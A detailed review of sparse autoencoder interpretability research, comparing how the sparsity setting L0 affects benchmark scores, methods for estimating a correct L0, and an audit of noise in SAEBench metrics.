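$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of absorbing latents}}{\text{contribution of absorbing latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

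If the main latents contribute 3 and the others contribute 1, absorption on that token is 0.25. Absorption is 0 on tokens where the main latents account for the whole direction.

Absorption falls as L0 rises, which is an improvement. With more latents active, an SAE is under less pressure to use a specific latent in place of a general one. The method of counting absorbing latents is unlikely to have produced this trend. With the settings Karvonen and colleagues chose, any other active latent that adds to the first-letter direction counts as absorbing, however little it adds, so a higher L0 could easily have raised the score.

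Changing the architecture can also reduce absorption, even at a low L0. Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for Matryoshka, both at an L0 of 40. On average, BatchTopK also split each first letter over three latents, while Matryoshka used one. In another of their Matryoshka SAEs, with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents made up 22 of the 32 active ones. The nested loss keeps general latents firing even when few latents can be active.

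Low absorption is also weak evidence that L0 is correct. An SAE with far too many active latents is under no pressure to use fewer, so it could have low absorption and still mix features.

### Removing a concept: SCR and TPP

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, the training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. The test sets the 20 latents most closely tied to gender to zero and measures how well the classifier now identifies professions in balanced data:

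$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

The ideal accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the ideal is 90%, the score is 0.5. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, each with its own probe. It zeroes the latents for one class and measures how much accuracy that class's probe loses, minus the average loss in the other probes. If that class's probe drops 30 points and the others drop 5, the score is 0.25.

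SCR and TPP are closely related tests, but they respond differently to L0. SCR was sometimes best at moderate values, while TPP was best above 400, far outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into the same latent, so deleting one concept damages others. This explanation resembles Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument, but it should also apply to SCR.

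A higher L0 might also raise TPP by making the intervention stronger, without separating the concepts any better. At a higher L0, the average latent fires on more tokens, so zeroing 20 latents may remove more from a text. If zeroing them barely affects the right probe, TPP stays near zero even when the other probes are untouched. A stronger intervention does not explain SCR either, since SCR also zeroes 20 latents. Reporting the loss in the right probe separately from the loss in the others would show which of the two changes with L0.

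The differences on these tests are large enough to matter when comparing architectures. Bussmann and colleagues swept L0 from 20 to 320 and found that Matryoshka did considerably better than the other architectures on both SCR and TPP. Their sweep did not reach the L0s where TPP was best. Karvonen and colleagues found that above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often no longer did better than the other architectures on their tests.

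### RAVEL

RAVEL tests whether a researcher can change one fact about something without changing the others. For example, the researcher encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and copies some latent values from Tokyo to Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at preserving the others.

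RAVEL scores were highest above an L0 of 400, as with TPP. Karvonen and colleagues offer the same explanation, that at a low L0 a single latent represents several concepts. But RAVEL scores also depend on how well the SAE reconstructs the activation. In SCR and TPP, they add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the intervention, so whatever the SAE fails to capture stays in the activation. They leave the error out in RAVEL because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02. An SAE with a low L0 therefore passes a less accurate activation to the model, which may change facts that the intervention should leave alone.

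RAVEL also trains a mask to select which latents to copy, instead of taking a fixed 20. A higher L0 gives this mask more active latents to select from. So some of the rise in score may come from better reconstruction and a more flexible intervention rather than cleaner latents.

### Unlearning

The unlearning test is an attempt to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the model. It selects latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on ordinary texts, then sets them to negative values whenever they activate. The score is based on how far accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology, provided the model keeps at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions it could answer before.

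Karvonen and colleagues do not say whether the unlearning score rises or falls with L0. They had only one suitable set of questions, because Gemma 2 2B did too poorly on the others for them to measure forgetting. The score also depends heavily on the layer. On the Gemma Scope SAEs, it was near zero at the latest layer they tested in each model, whatever the width.

One reason to expect worse scores at high L0 is that the procedure discards latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, or 0.1% in a stricter setting. In an SAE of width 16,384, the average latent fires on about 0.1% of tokens at an L0 of 20 and on 4% at an L0 of 640. A high L0 therefore leaves fewer latents to choose from, though the useful ones may remain.

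### Steering

Steering adds a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations as it generates text, to push the text toward a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs of width 16,000, one for each combination of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B), five architectures and six L0s.

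They measured interpretability with the test described above. For steering, they sampled 100 latents per SAE and had the model answer ten instructions while they added each latent's direction at six strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

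Wang and colleagues then compared the SAEs in pairs. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs where the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share where it steers worse. Over all 90 SAEs it was 0.30, a fairly weak association. It varied with L0:

| L0, approximately | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
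| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Each row covers 15 SAEs, which form 105 pairs. At an L0 of about 50, the two rankings put 81 pairs in the same order and 24 in opposite orders. At about 520, they put 41 in the same order and 64 in opposite orders. Only the first row is clearly distinguishable from chance. Each row mixes three language models, so some of the correlation could come from one model being easy both to interpret and to steer.

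These correlations are between interpretability and steering scores, so they do not show how steering changes with L0. Within four of the five architectures, the two scores were positively correlated, so if interpretability falls as L0 rises, steering may fall too. This evidence is indirect, and each architecture's group again mixes SAEs from three models. In the fifth architecture, Gated SAEs, the correlation was −0.20.

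Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect the opposite, that low L0s are partly why steering with SAEs often disappoints. If a latent mixes several features, steering with it pushes the model toward all of them at once, even if they never occur together, as with an animal that is a dog, a cat and a bird. It also pushes in the negative direction of anti-correlated features, which may not correspond to any concept. This explanation is plausible, but the data from Wang and colleagues do not settle it. One could test it by steering toward the same concepts with SAEs at different L0s.

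Such a test would also need to control for which latents it uses. Without selection, steering scores averaged 0.13 to 0.17 on the three models. Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed how concentrated the model's next-word predictions were, and the averages rose to between 0.29 and 0.40. After this selection, an SAE's interpretability no longer predicted how much its steering improved at any of the six L0s. Steering scores could therefore differ between two L0s because more of the sampled latents are usable for steering at one of them, even if the best latents are equally good at both.

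### Choosing an L0 when the scores disagree

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for every task, and suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. Whether that range is suitable depends on which scores one cares about. It is below the probing peak that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found and far below the best values for TPP and RAVEL. Using it for a comparison also favors Matryoshka, which led on five of the eight scores, especially at L0s from 40 to 200.

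The disagreement between metrics is evidence against a simple version of the correct-L0 view, in which one L0 is best on every metric. It is weaker evidence against the claim that one L0 gives the cleanest latents. Loss recovered would rise with L0 even if the latents became worse, and RAVEL scores may rise partly for the same reason. Absorption can fall simply because a higher L0 lets the SAE use more latents on each input. Sparse probing is more informative because its score can fall when L0 is either too low or too high, but the L0 at which it peaks may depend on $k$ and on the architecture.

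The best L0 may also depend on the size of the model. Bussmann and colleagues tested SAEs on a small chess-playing model, where they could check the latents against the positions of the pieces. The architectures tended to score best at L0s of 150 or less, and Matryoshka scored worse above that. An L0 of 150 is large relative to the chess model's activations, which have only 512 dimensions. The largest language model in these L0 sweeps, Gemma 2 9B, is small by current standards, so a value such as 200 may not carry over to much larger models.

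In the table, "mostly" marks results from Karvonen and colleagues on scores that Chanin did not work on.

| Score | As L0 rises | Best L0 | Source | Independent of Chanin's group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Improves | Highest tested | Karvonen and colleagues | Mostly |
| Sparse probing, Gemma 2 9B | Improves | Highest available | Kantamneni and colleagues | Yes |
| Sparse probing, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Peaks | About 200 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | No |
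| Single-latent probing, Gemma 2 2B | Sometimes peaks | Moderate, but above 200 for wide L1 SAEs | Karvonen and colleagues | Mostly |
| Automated interpretability | Often worsens | Low | Karvonen and colleagues | Mostly |
| Feature absorption | Improves (less absorption) | High | Karvonen and colleagues | No, Chanin helped build the score |
| SCR | Sometimes peaks | Moderate | Karvonen and colleagues | Mostly |
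| TPP | Improves | Above 400 | Karvonen and colleagues | Mostly |
| RAVEL | Improves | Above 400 | Karvonen and colleagues | Mostly |
| Unlearning | No stated direction | Unknown | Karvonen and colleagues | Mostly |
| Steering | Unclear, perhaps worsens | Unknown | Wang and colleagues | Yes |
| Chess positions | Best at the low end | 150 or less | Bussmann and colleagues | Yes |

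## Whether a language model has a correct L0, and how to estimate it

The tasks in the language-model benchmarks favour different L0s, so their scores alone cannot settle whether one value is correct. The argument for a correct value starts from the linear representation hypothesis. If activations are sums of discrete features, each feature $i$ is active on some share $p_i$ of tokens, and the average number of active features is the sum of those shares. Suppose an SAE represents a set $H$ of these features, and each latent fires exactly when its feature is active. Its L0 is then

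$$L0^* = \sum_{i \in H} p_i$$

With three features active on 50%, 20% and 5% of tokens, $L0^*$ is 0.75. At any other L0, at least one latent fires too often or too rarely. So far the argument is close to a definition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also make the empirical claim that training at the wrong L0 damages the directions the latents learn.

Some independent theory supports the idea that the features are not arbitrary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that $M$ features describe every activation exactly, with at most $K$ active at once. They prove that any other exact description must sometimes use at least $K$ features at once, and at least $2K$ if it has fewer than $M$ features in total. They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree alone, that person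 needs a second word that subtracts the sidewalk.

The proof assumes that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with sufficiently varied magnitudes. The two-feature example after Theorem F.1 breaks this assumption because its features always have magnitude 1, and a mixed dictionary describes its data perfectly. Language probably breaks the assumption too, because some concepts exclude each other.

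Peng and colleagues' $K$ is also the maximum number of latents that can be active on each input, whereas L0 is the average number. They keep the same maximum for SAEs of every width, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect narrower SAEs to need a lower L0. The two positions are compatible because a narrow SAE can use fewer than $K$ latents on most inputs. A TopK SAE cannot easily do this because it normally uses all $K$ latents on every input.

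### One value for each width, layer and dataset

$L0^*$ varies within a single language model, depending on the SAE's width, the layer and the data. A wider SAE represents more features, each layer has its own features, and a feature for line breaks in computer code is active far more often in code than in poetry. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and claim only that an L0 is correct for an SAE on a given training distribution. That is enough for comparing architectures, since the SAEs being compared normally have the same width, layer and data.

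Architectures of equal width may have different values of $L0^*$, because the formula depends on which features the SAE represents, and two architectures may learn different ones. An SAE whose latents represent rare features has a lower $L0^*$ than one whose latents represent common features.

### Too low and too high at once

A sparse autoencoder can reach $L0^*$ even if its latents fire incorrectly, because the errors can cancel. For example, suppose two features are active on 10% and 2% of tokens, but their latents each fire on 6%. Together the latents add the correct total of 0.12 to L0, though the first fires too rarely and the second fires three times as often as it should.

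Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the shared threshold in BatchTopK SAEs causes this. Their evidence is a histogram of *decoder projections*, the values obtained by projecting training activations onto every decoder direction. A clean direction should be nearly perpendicular to most activations, so its projections should cluster around zero. The projections should spread out if the direction mixes many features, because it then overlaps with more activations, both positively and negatively.

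On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the histogram of projections had a wide peak around zero at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and a much narrower one at 200. At 750 the peak was narrower still, but a second hump appeared at projections above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some latents were cleaner at 750 than at 200 while others had become more mixed, so that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. Separate histograms for individual latents could confirm this, but the histogram here pools all of them.

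The BatchTopK latents shared one threshold, and rescaling could not compensate for this because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fixed the decoder directions at unit length. In their JumpReLU SAEs, thresholds differed more between latents as L0 rose, which they interpreted as each latent settling near its own correct threshold. The average threshold also rose, so part of the wider spread may just be a change of scale.

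If they are right, a BatchTopK SAE may have no setting at which every latent fires correctly, even though $L0^*$ exists. Its best L0 would be a compromise and could differ from that of a JumpReLU SAE.

### Features that split

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) most directly challenges the idea of a fixed set of features, using two tests on SAEs of different widths. The first test inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of them improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was missing information. The other test trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and finds that the first SAE's latents often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE, so they are not indivisible. Leask recommends choosing the SAE size that suits the task.

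Splitting changes L0 without changing the reconstruction. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives a simple example with two features, A and B. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". Both versions reconstruct every input perfectly. If A and B are each active on 40% of inputs and together on 16%, the first version has an average L0 of 0.8 and the second 0.64. Identifying the correct L0 here therefore requires first deciding which version has the right units.

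Peng and colleagues reply that splitting may be temporary. Their theory predicts that a general feature lost as an SAE gets wider will return once the SAE is wide enough to hold both it and its specialised versions. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. In three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and biological species), the SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes, and some general features faded and then returned.

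That is good evidence against the view that latents only get finer as SAEs grow. It does not refute Leask, because a latent can persist across widths and still be a combination of simpler ones. Nobody has shown that the result carries over from embedding models to the token-by-token activations used in most SAE research.

### Different seeds, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than L1 SAEs did, even at comparable sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

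A correct L0 could exist even though seeds disagree, for either of two reasons. The language model may have far more features than the autoencoder has latents, in which case different seeds could find different rare features and agree on the common ones. This would fit the persistence Peng and colleagues found among a few thousand latents. The L0 may also have been too high, which made the outcome of training more or less arbitrary in the synthetic experiments. Researchers could test the second explanation by training several seeds at each L0. If it is right, agreement between seeds should peak near the correct value.

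### Concepts that fill several dimensions

The count is also ambiguous if some concepts are not single directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses the image model DINOv3 to compare ordinary SAEs with versions whose units are small blocks of dimensions. At the same reconstruction quality, blocks gave a shorter description of the activations at every width and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions did best. An active block of three dimensions might add one or three to L0, depending on whether we count concepts or directions.

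The problem is worse if part of an activation isn't sparse. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a stylised model of reasoning in which one direction is stable and the rest of the activation varies randomly along many others. Every direction is then active on nearly every input, so the true L0 is the full number of directions, and an SAE sparse enough to be readable has to suppress most of the variation. This structure is assumed rather than measured, but it shows how a language model could have a well-defined average number of active directions that would be useless as an SAE's L0 setting.

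These objections don't refute the conditional claim that if activations consist of discrete features, an SAE of a given width should match how often those features occur. Whether a real model's activations are close enough to this description is an empirical question, and the estimators of L0 provide some indirect evidence.

### Decoder similarity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimator needs no labels. It is the mean absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

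$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} \lvert \cos(w_i, w_j) \rvert$$

Here $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and the sum includes each of the $h(h-1)/2$ pairs once. For example, take three latents in four dimensions:

$$w_1 = (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), \quad w_2 = (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6), \quad w_3 = (0, 0, 0.8, -0.6)$$

Each of the three latents consists mostly of its own feature plus some of a shared fourth feature, which has a negative coefficient in $w_3$. The pairwise similarities are 0.36, −0.36 and −0.36, so their mean absolute value, $c_{\text{dec}}$, is 0.36. Without the absolute values, they would partly cancel and the mean would be −0.12. If each latent contained only its own feature, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would be 0.

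Theorem G.1 generalises this example to perpendicular features $f_1, \dots, f_h$ and a further perpendicular feature $g$, with an amount $\gamma_i$ of $g$ mixed into latent $i$. The similarity between latents $i$ and $j$ is then $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. If at least two latents contain some of $g$, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is above zero, whereas it is exactly zero for the correct dictionary.

Latents can mix features even when $c_{\text{dec}}$ is low. The directions $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are perpendicular, so their $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0, but each mixes $f_1$ and $f_2$ equally. A low value only rules out mixing in which many latents share the same feature, which is the kind Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect when L0 is too low.

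In the fifty-feature experiment, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11 across five random seeds. The minimum stayed in roughly the same place when the fifty features were squeezed into 40 dimensions, which forces them to overlap. For SAEs with half as many latents, the minimum was near the expected L0 of 7.6. In all these cases the true features were perpendicular or close to it. If a language model gives related concepts similar directions, the correct dictionary will have a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$ than some incorrect ones.

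### Elbows and flat minima on language models

On layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, as in the synthetic experiments. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range above that, with the minimum somewhere in the flat part. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look for the "elbow", the point just before $c_{\text{dec}}$ jumps as L0 decreases. For both models, the elbow was at an L0 of around 200, where sparse probing performance also peaked.

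This rule differs from the one that worked on synthetic data, which was to take the minimum. An elbow is also harder to locate exactly than a minimum, and they had the probing results to compare it with. The match with probing is still evidence, since $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses only the decoder and the probes use only labelled activations. It would be stronger evidence if they had fixed the rule before seeing the probing scores.

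A rough calculation, not from the paper, helps to explain the shape of these curves. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.0166. If every latent also contained a share $\gamma$ of one common feature, the average would change as follows:

| Share of the common feature, $\gamma$ | $c_{\text{dec}}$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0166 |
| 0.1 | 0.0185 |
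| 0.2 | 0.0404 |

Light mixing barely changes the value, while moderate mixing more than doubles it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that systematic mixing typically outweighs the random overlap between features, but in this example this holds only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.14. The elbow may therefore mark the L0 at which mixing becomes severe, and milder mixing could continue above it. Averaging over all pairs also hides mixing that affects only some latents. If a tenth of the latents share a component, only 1% of the pairs are affected.

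On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the minimum was at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK but 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. If the correct L0 depended only on the model, layer, data and width, the two minima should agree. Perhaps the architectures learn different features, or BatchTopK's shared threshold forces an early compromise, or the measure is not precise enough to distinguish 200 from 300. If either of the first two explanations is right, no single value would be correct for both architectures in a comparison at equal L0.

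Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge most of these limits. They recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ for ruling out clearly wrong L0s, especially ones that are too low, and advise using it alongside probing where labels exist. It agrees less closely with probing results at high L0. They think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where there may be no labelled benchmark. They studied only a few layers because each estimate requires a sweep of trained SAEs.

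### Searching for L0 during training

A search within a single training run would remove the need for a sweep. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried one that changes L0 slightly every 100 steps, measures the resulting change in $c_{\text{dec}}$, and divides it by the change in L0 to estimate a slope. A standard optimiser then adjusts L0 to lower $c_{\text{dec}}$.

Several things make this difficult. The curve is almost flat above the correct L0, so the slope is a poor guide to how much further L0 should fall. The decoder takes many steps to respond to a new L0, which makes it easy to overshoot, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ is noisy from one step to the next. An SAE may not recover from a period at too low an L0, so the search has to start high and come down slowly.

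They add a small bias to the estimated slope to keep L0 moving down across the flat region. As printed, the formula makes the slope more negative, which would push L0 *up* under an ordinary optimiser, so the sign is probably a mistake. They report that the method worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The starting L0, the bias, the learning rate and the limits on each change all mattered, so for now the method requires choosing several settings instead of one.

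### Description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues start from a different idea of what makes a dictionary good. Imagine sending activations to a friend who already has the SAE's decoder. For each token, the sender has to say which latents are active and how strongly. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits at an acceptable reconstruction error. For an SAE with $D$ latents and $B$ bits of precision per activation, an approximate upper bound on the message is

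$$\text{DL} \lesssim L0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A public SAE for GPT-2 Small has an L0 of 65 and about 25,000 latents. With 7 bits for each activation and 14.6 bits to identify its latent, each token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits. Sending the raw activation's 768 numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could hold one latent for every possible 128-token text, with an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE's 1,405.

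In the example with features A and B, description length also gives a rule for when to split. Entropy, the average number of bits an efficient code needs, is the measure of description length here. If both features are active together on 16% of inputs, as expected by chance, separate latents need 1.94 bits and the split version needs 2.22. If they are active together on 36% of inputs, the split version needs only 1.43 bits, fewer than separate latents. A researcher who wanted latents for the underlying features would still prefer separate latents for A and B in that case.

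Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, but not on a language model. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with various widths and L0s, kept those with about the same error, and picked the one with the shortest description. Its latents looked like pen strokes, whereas denser SAEs learned small fragments and sparser ones learned almost whole digits.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length cannot pick an L0 for a given width. At a fixed width, the error changes with L0, so only one L0 meets a chosen error, which leaves no other L0 to compare it with. The method instead selects a combination of width and L0, which depends on how much error the researcher accepts.

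Choosing an SAE by the bound can also lead to a much sparser one than choosing by $c_{\text{dec}}$. By the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, an SAE with 131,072 latents and a $K$ of 128 has about the same error as one that is eighteen times as wide with a $K$ of 32. At 7 bits per activation, the first needs about 3,070 bits per token and the second about 900. The second SAE's shorter description length doesn't mean that its latents are cleaner.

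### Letting each input decide

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how many latents each input needs. If the decoder directions are nearly perpendicular and of unit length, the squared length of an activation is close to the sum of its squared latent activations. The paper's *top-AFA* SAE adds latents from strongest to weakest until the square root of this sum is as close as possible to the activation's length. For an activation of length 5 and latents of 4, 3, 1 and 1, it keeps the first two, because $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$.

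They prove a bound on the error of this approximation, but it is uninformative at realistic sizes. It gives an upper limit on the latent activations only if the largest similarity between any two directions is below $1/(h-1)$, which is about 0.00008 for their SAEs. Random overlaps often cancel, so the approximation may still be good in practice. A more serious problem is that length doesn't determine how many latents are active. For example, one latent with an activation of 5 gives the same length as twenty-five latents with activations of 1.

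On GPT-2 Small, the method gave very high L0s. They depended on the weight of an extra loss term that encourages the lengths to match. These are the results for layer 6:

| Weight of the length-matching loss | L0 | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 315 | 0.1321 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.0291 |
| 1/32 (recommended) | 2,037 | 0.0002 |
| 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.0002 |

L0 varies more than sevenfold with the loss weight, although Lee and colleagues say the method removes the need to tune $K$. They also report errors as low as TopK's or lower, but at the recommended setting L0 is more than twice the activation's 768 dimensions, and 768 independent directions are enough to reconstruct any activation. An ordinary TopK SAE with a $K$ of 1,024 reached practically the same error.

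Other recent methods automate parts of the problem. *AdaptiveK* (2025) trains a linear probe to estimate a text's complexity and gives more complex texts more latents. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) proposes VAEase, a probabilistic design whose loss lets the number of active latents differ between inputs. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) adjusts its sparsity penalty during training to reach a preset target, much like the controller in *SynthSAEBench*. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) starts from an existing SAE and sets the target L0 to a chosen fraction of that SAE's L0, so if the original was too sparse, the new one will usually be too.

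| Method | Set automatically | Still chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Search on $c_{\text{dec}}$ (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | L0 | Starting L0 and several search settings |
| Top-AFA (Lee and colleagues) | Active latents per input | Weight of the length-matching loss |
| *AdaptiveK* | $K$ per input | Smallest and largest $K$ |
| *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* | Penalty weight | Target sparsity |
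| *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* | Shape of the activation function | Target as a fraction of another SAE's L0 |

Only the search on $c_{\text{dec}}$ is meant to find the L0 at which latents mix least. The two 2026 methods in the table need a target set before training starts.

### Are most public SAEs too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. They collected the L0s of open-source SAEs listed in both Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, and the software library SAELens. Most were below 100. For comparison, they estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250.

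Newer releases are still below that range. The highest L0 targets in Gemma Scope 2 are roughly 60 to 150. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) used one of the sparser Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Gemma 3 4B and found an average of 10.9 active latents on 85 prompts. If the estimate for Gemma 2 2B also applied to Gemma 3 4B, that SAE's L0 would be about a twentieth of the correct value.

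But the survey covers models of different sizes, and there is no reason to expect the same L0 to be right for all of them. Dividing L0 by the number of dimensions is a crude way to compare them:

| SAE or estimate | L0 | Dimensions | L0 as a share of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, estimate for layer 12 | 200–250 | 2,304 | 9–11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, estimate for layer 7 | About 200 | 2,048 | 10% |
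| GPT-2 Small, public SAE | 65 | 768 | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope 2 SAE | 10.9 | 2,560 | 0.4% |

By this measure the GPT-2 SAE, with an L0 well below 100, is about as dense as the estimates for Gemma and Llama. The correct L0 may grow in proportion to the dimensions or stay at 200, but nobody has shown either. Width also matters, so a fair survey would compare each SAE with an estimate for its own model, layer and width.

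Other SAEs have the opposite fault of being too dense. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports median L0s of roughly 20% to 50% of the model's dimensions for three architectures, including JumpReLU, and about 127% for Gated SAEs. It argues that codes this dense no longer divide an activation into a few meaningful parts.

Wide SAEs on models similar to Gemma 2 2B are probably too sparse at an L0 of 50 or less, since both $c_{\text{dec}}$ and probing results get clearly worse at low L0 on the two models that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested. It is harder to say that an L0 of 100 to 150 is wrong, because some of the curves are quite flat and the estimate differs considerably between architectures. The group has published no estimate for much larger models.

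## Audits of the scores used to choose L0 and rank architectures

The L0 estimate of about 200 for Gemma and Llama depends partly on a peak in sparse probing scores, and an L0 chosen with a noisy or misleading score will be unreliable. In 2026, Chanin audited six SAEBench scores: SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability, the default version of sparse probing, which has five datasets, and a version called *sae-probes*, which has the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin helped build SAEBench and used much the same probing tasks to estimate the correct L0, so the audit is not an independent check on that estimate.

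### Repeat runs on one SAE

Chanin first computed each score five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The SAE came from Gemma Scope, had about 65,000 latents, and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Any difference between the five runs comes from randomness in the evaluation, such as which examples or latents it samples.

From the standard deviation $s$ of the five runs, Chanin calculated how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level:

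$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because both scores are noisy. The factor is 2.78 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. It would be 1.96 if $s$ were known exactly.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
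| Default sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Default sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP is the noisiest score relative to its average. With 20 latents removed, it averaged 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.016, so another SAE would need to score more than twice that average to be reliably better.

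The RAVEL score looks stable, with a standard deviation of 0.001, but only because its two parts offset each other. The standard deviation was 0.019 for success at changing the chosen fact and 0.018 for success at preserving the other facts. If the two varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. Runs that changed the chosen fact more often must therefore have preserved the others less often, by almost the same amount.

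These thresholds are rules of thumb, because the noise depends on the SAE. For default sparse probing at $k = 1$, the standard deviation was 0.009 on this SAE but 0.003 on one for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging several runs also helps. By Chanin's formula, the threshold falls to about $2.3\,s$ with three runs per SAE and $1.5\,s$ with five. (The paper gives 1.6 and 1.0, which do not follow from the formula.)

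### Scores during training

The second test used SAEs that Chanin trained on the same layer and scored repeatedly during training. The first set had four SAEs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka at $K = 50$ and $K = 100$, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens. For each score, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs by the jitter between checkpoints. The ratio was about 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 4.2 for default sparse probing at $k = 1$, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Several scores therefore distinguish these SAEs, but the ratio does not show whether the scores differ because of the architecture or because of $K$. Reconstruction error would differ between $K = 50$ and $K = 100$ even if the two architectures were identical.

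The second set had four Matryoshka variants, all with $K = 100$, which differed only in how many nested groups they sampled at each training step. Chanin trained each from three seeds. The variant explained more than a fifth of the variation on only 7 of 34 scores, a level that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Four of these scores were basic measures such as reconstruction error and the share of latents still alive. The others were sae-probes at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ and RAVEL. For default sparse probing at $k = 1$, the variant explained 5% of the variation and the training seed explained 71%.

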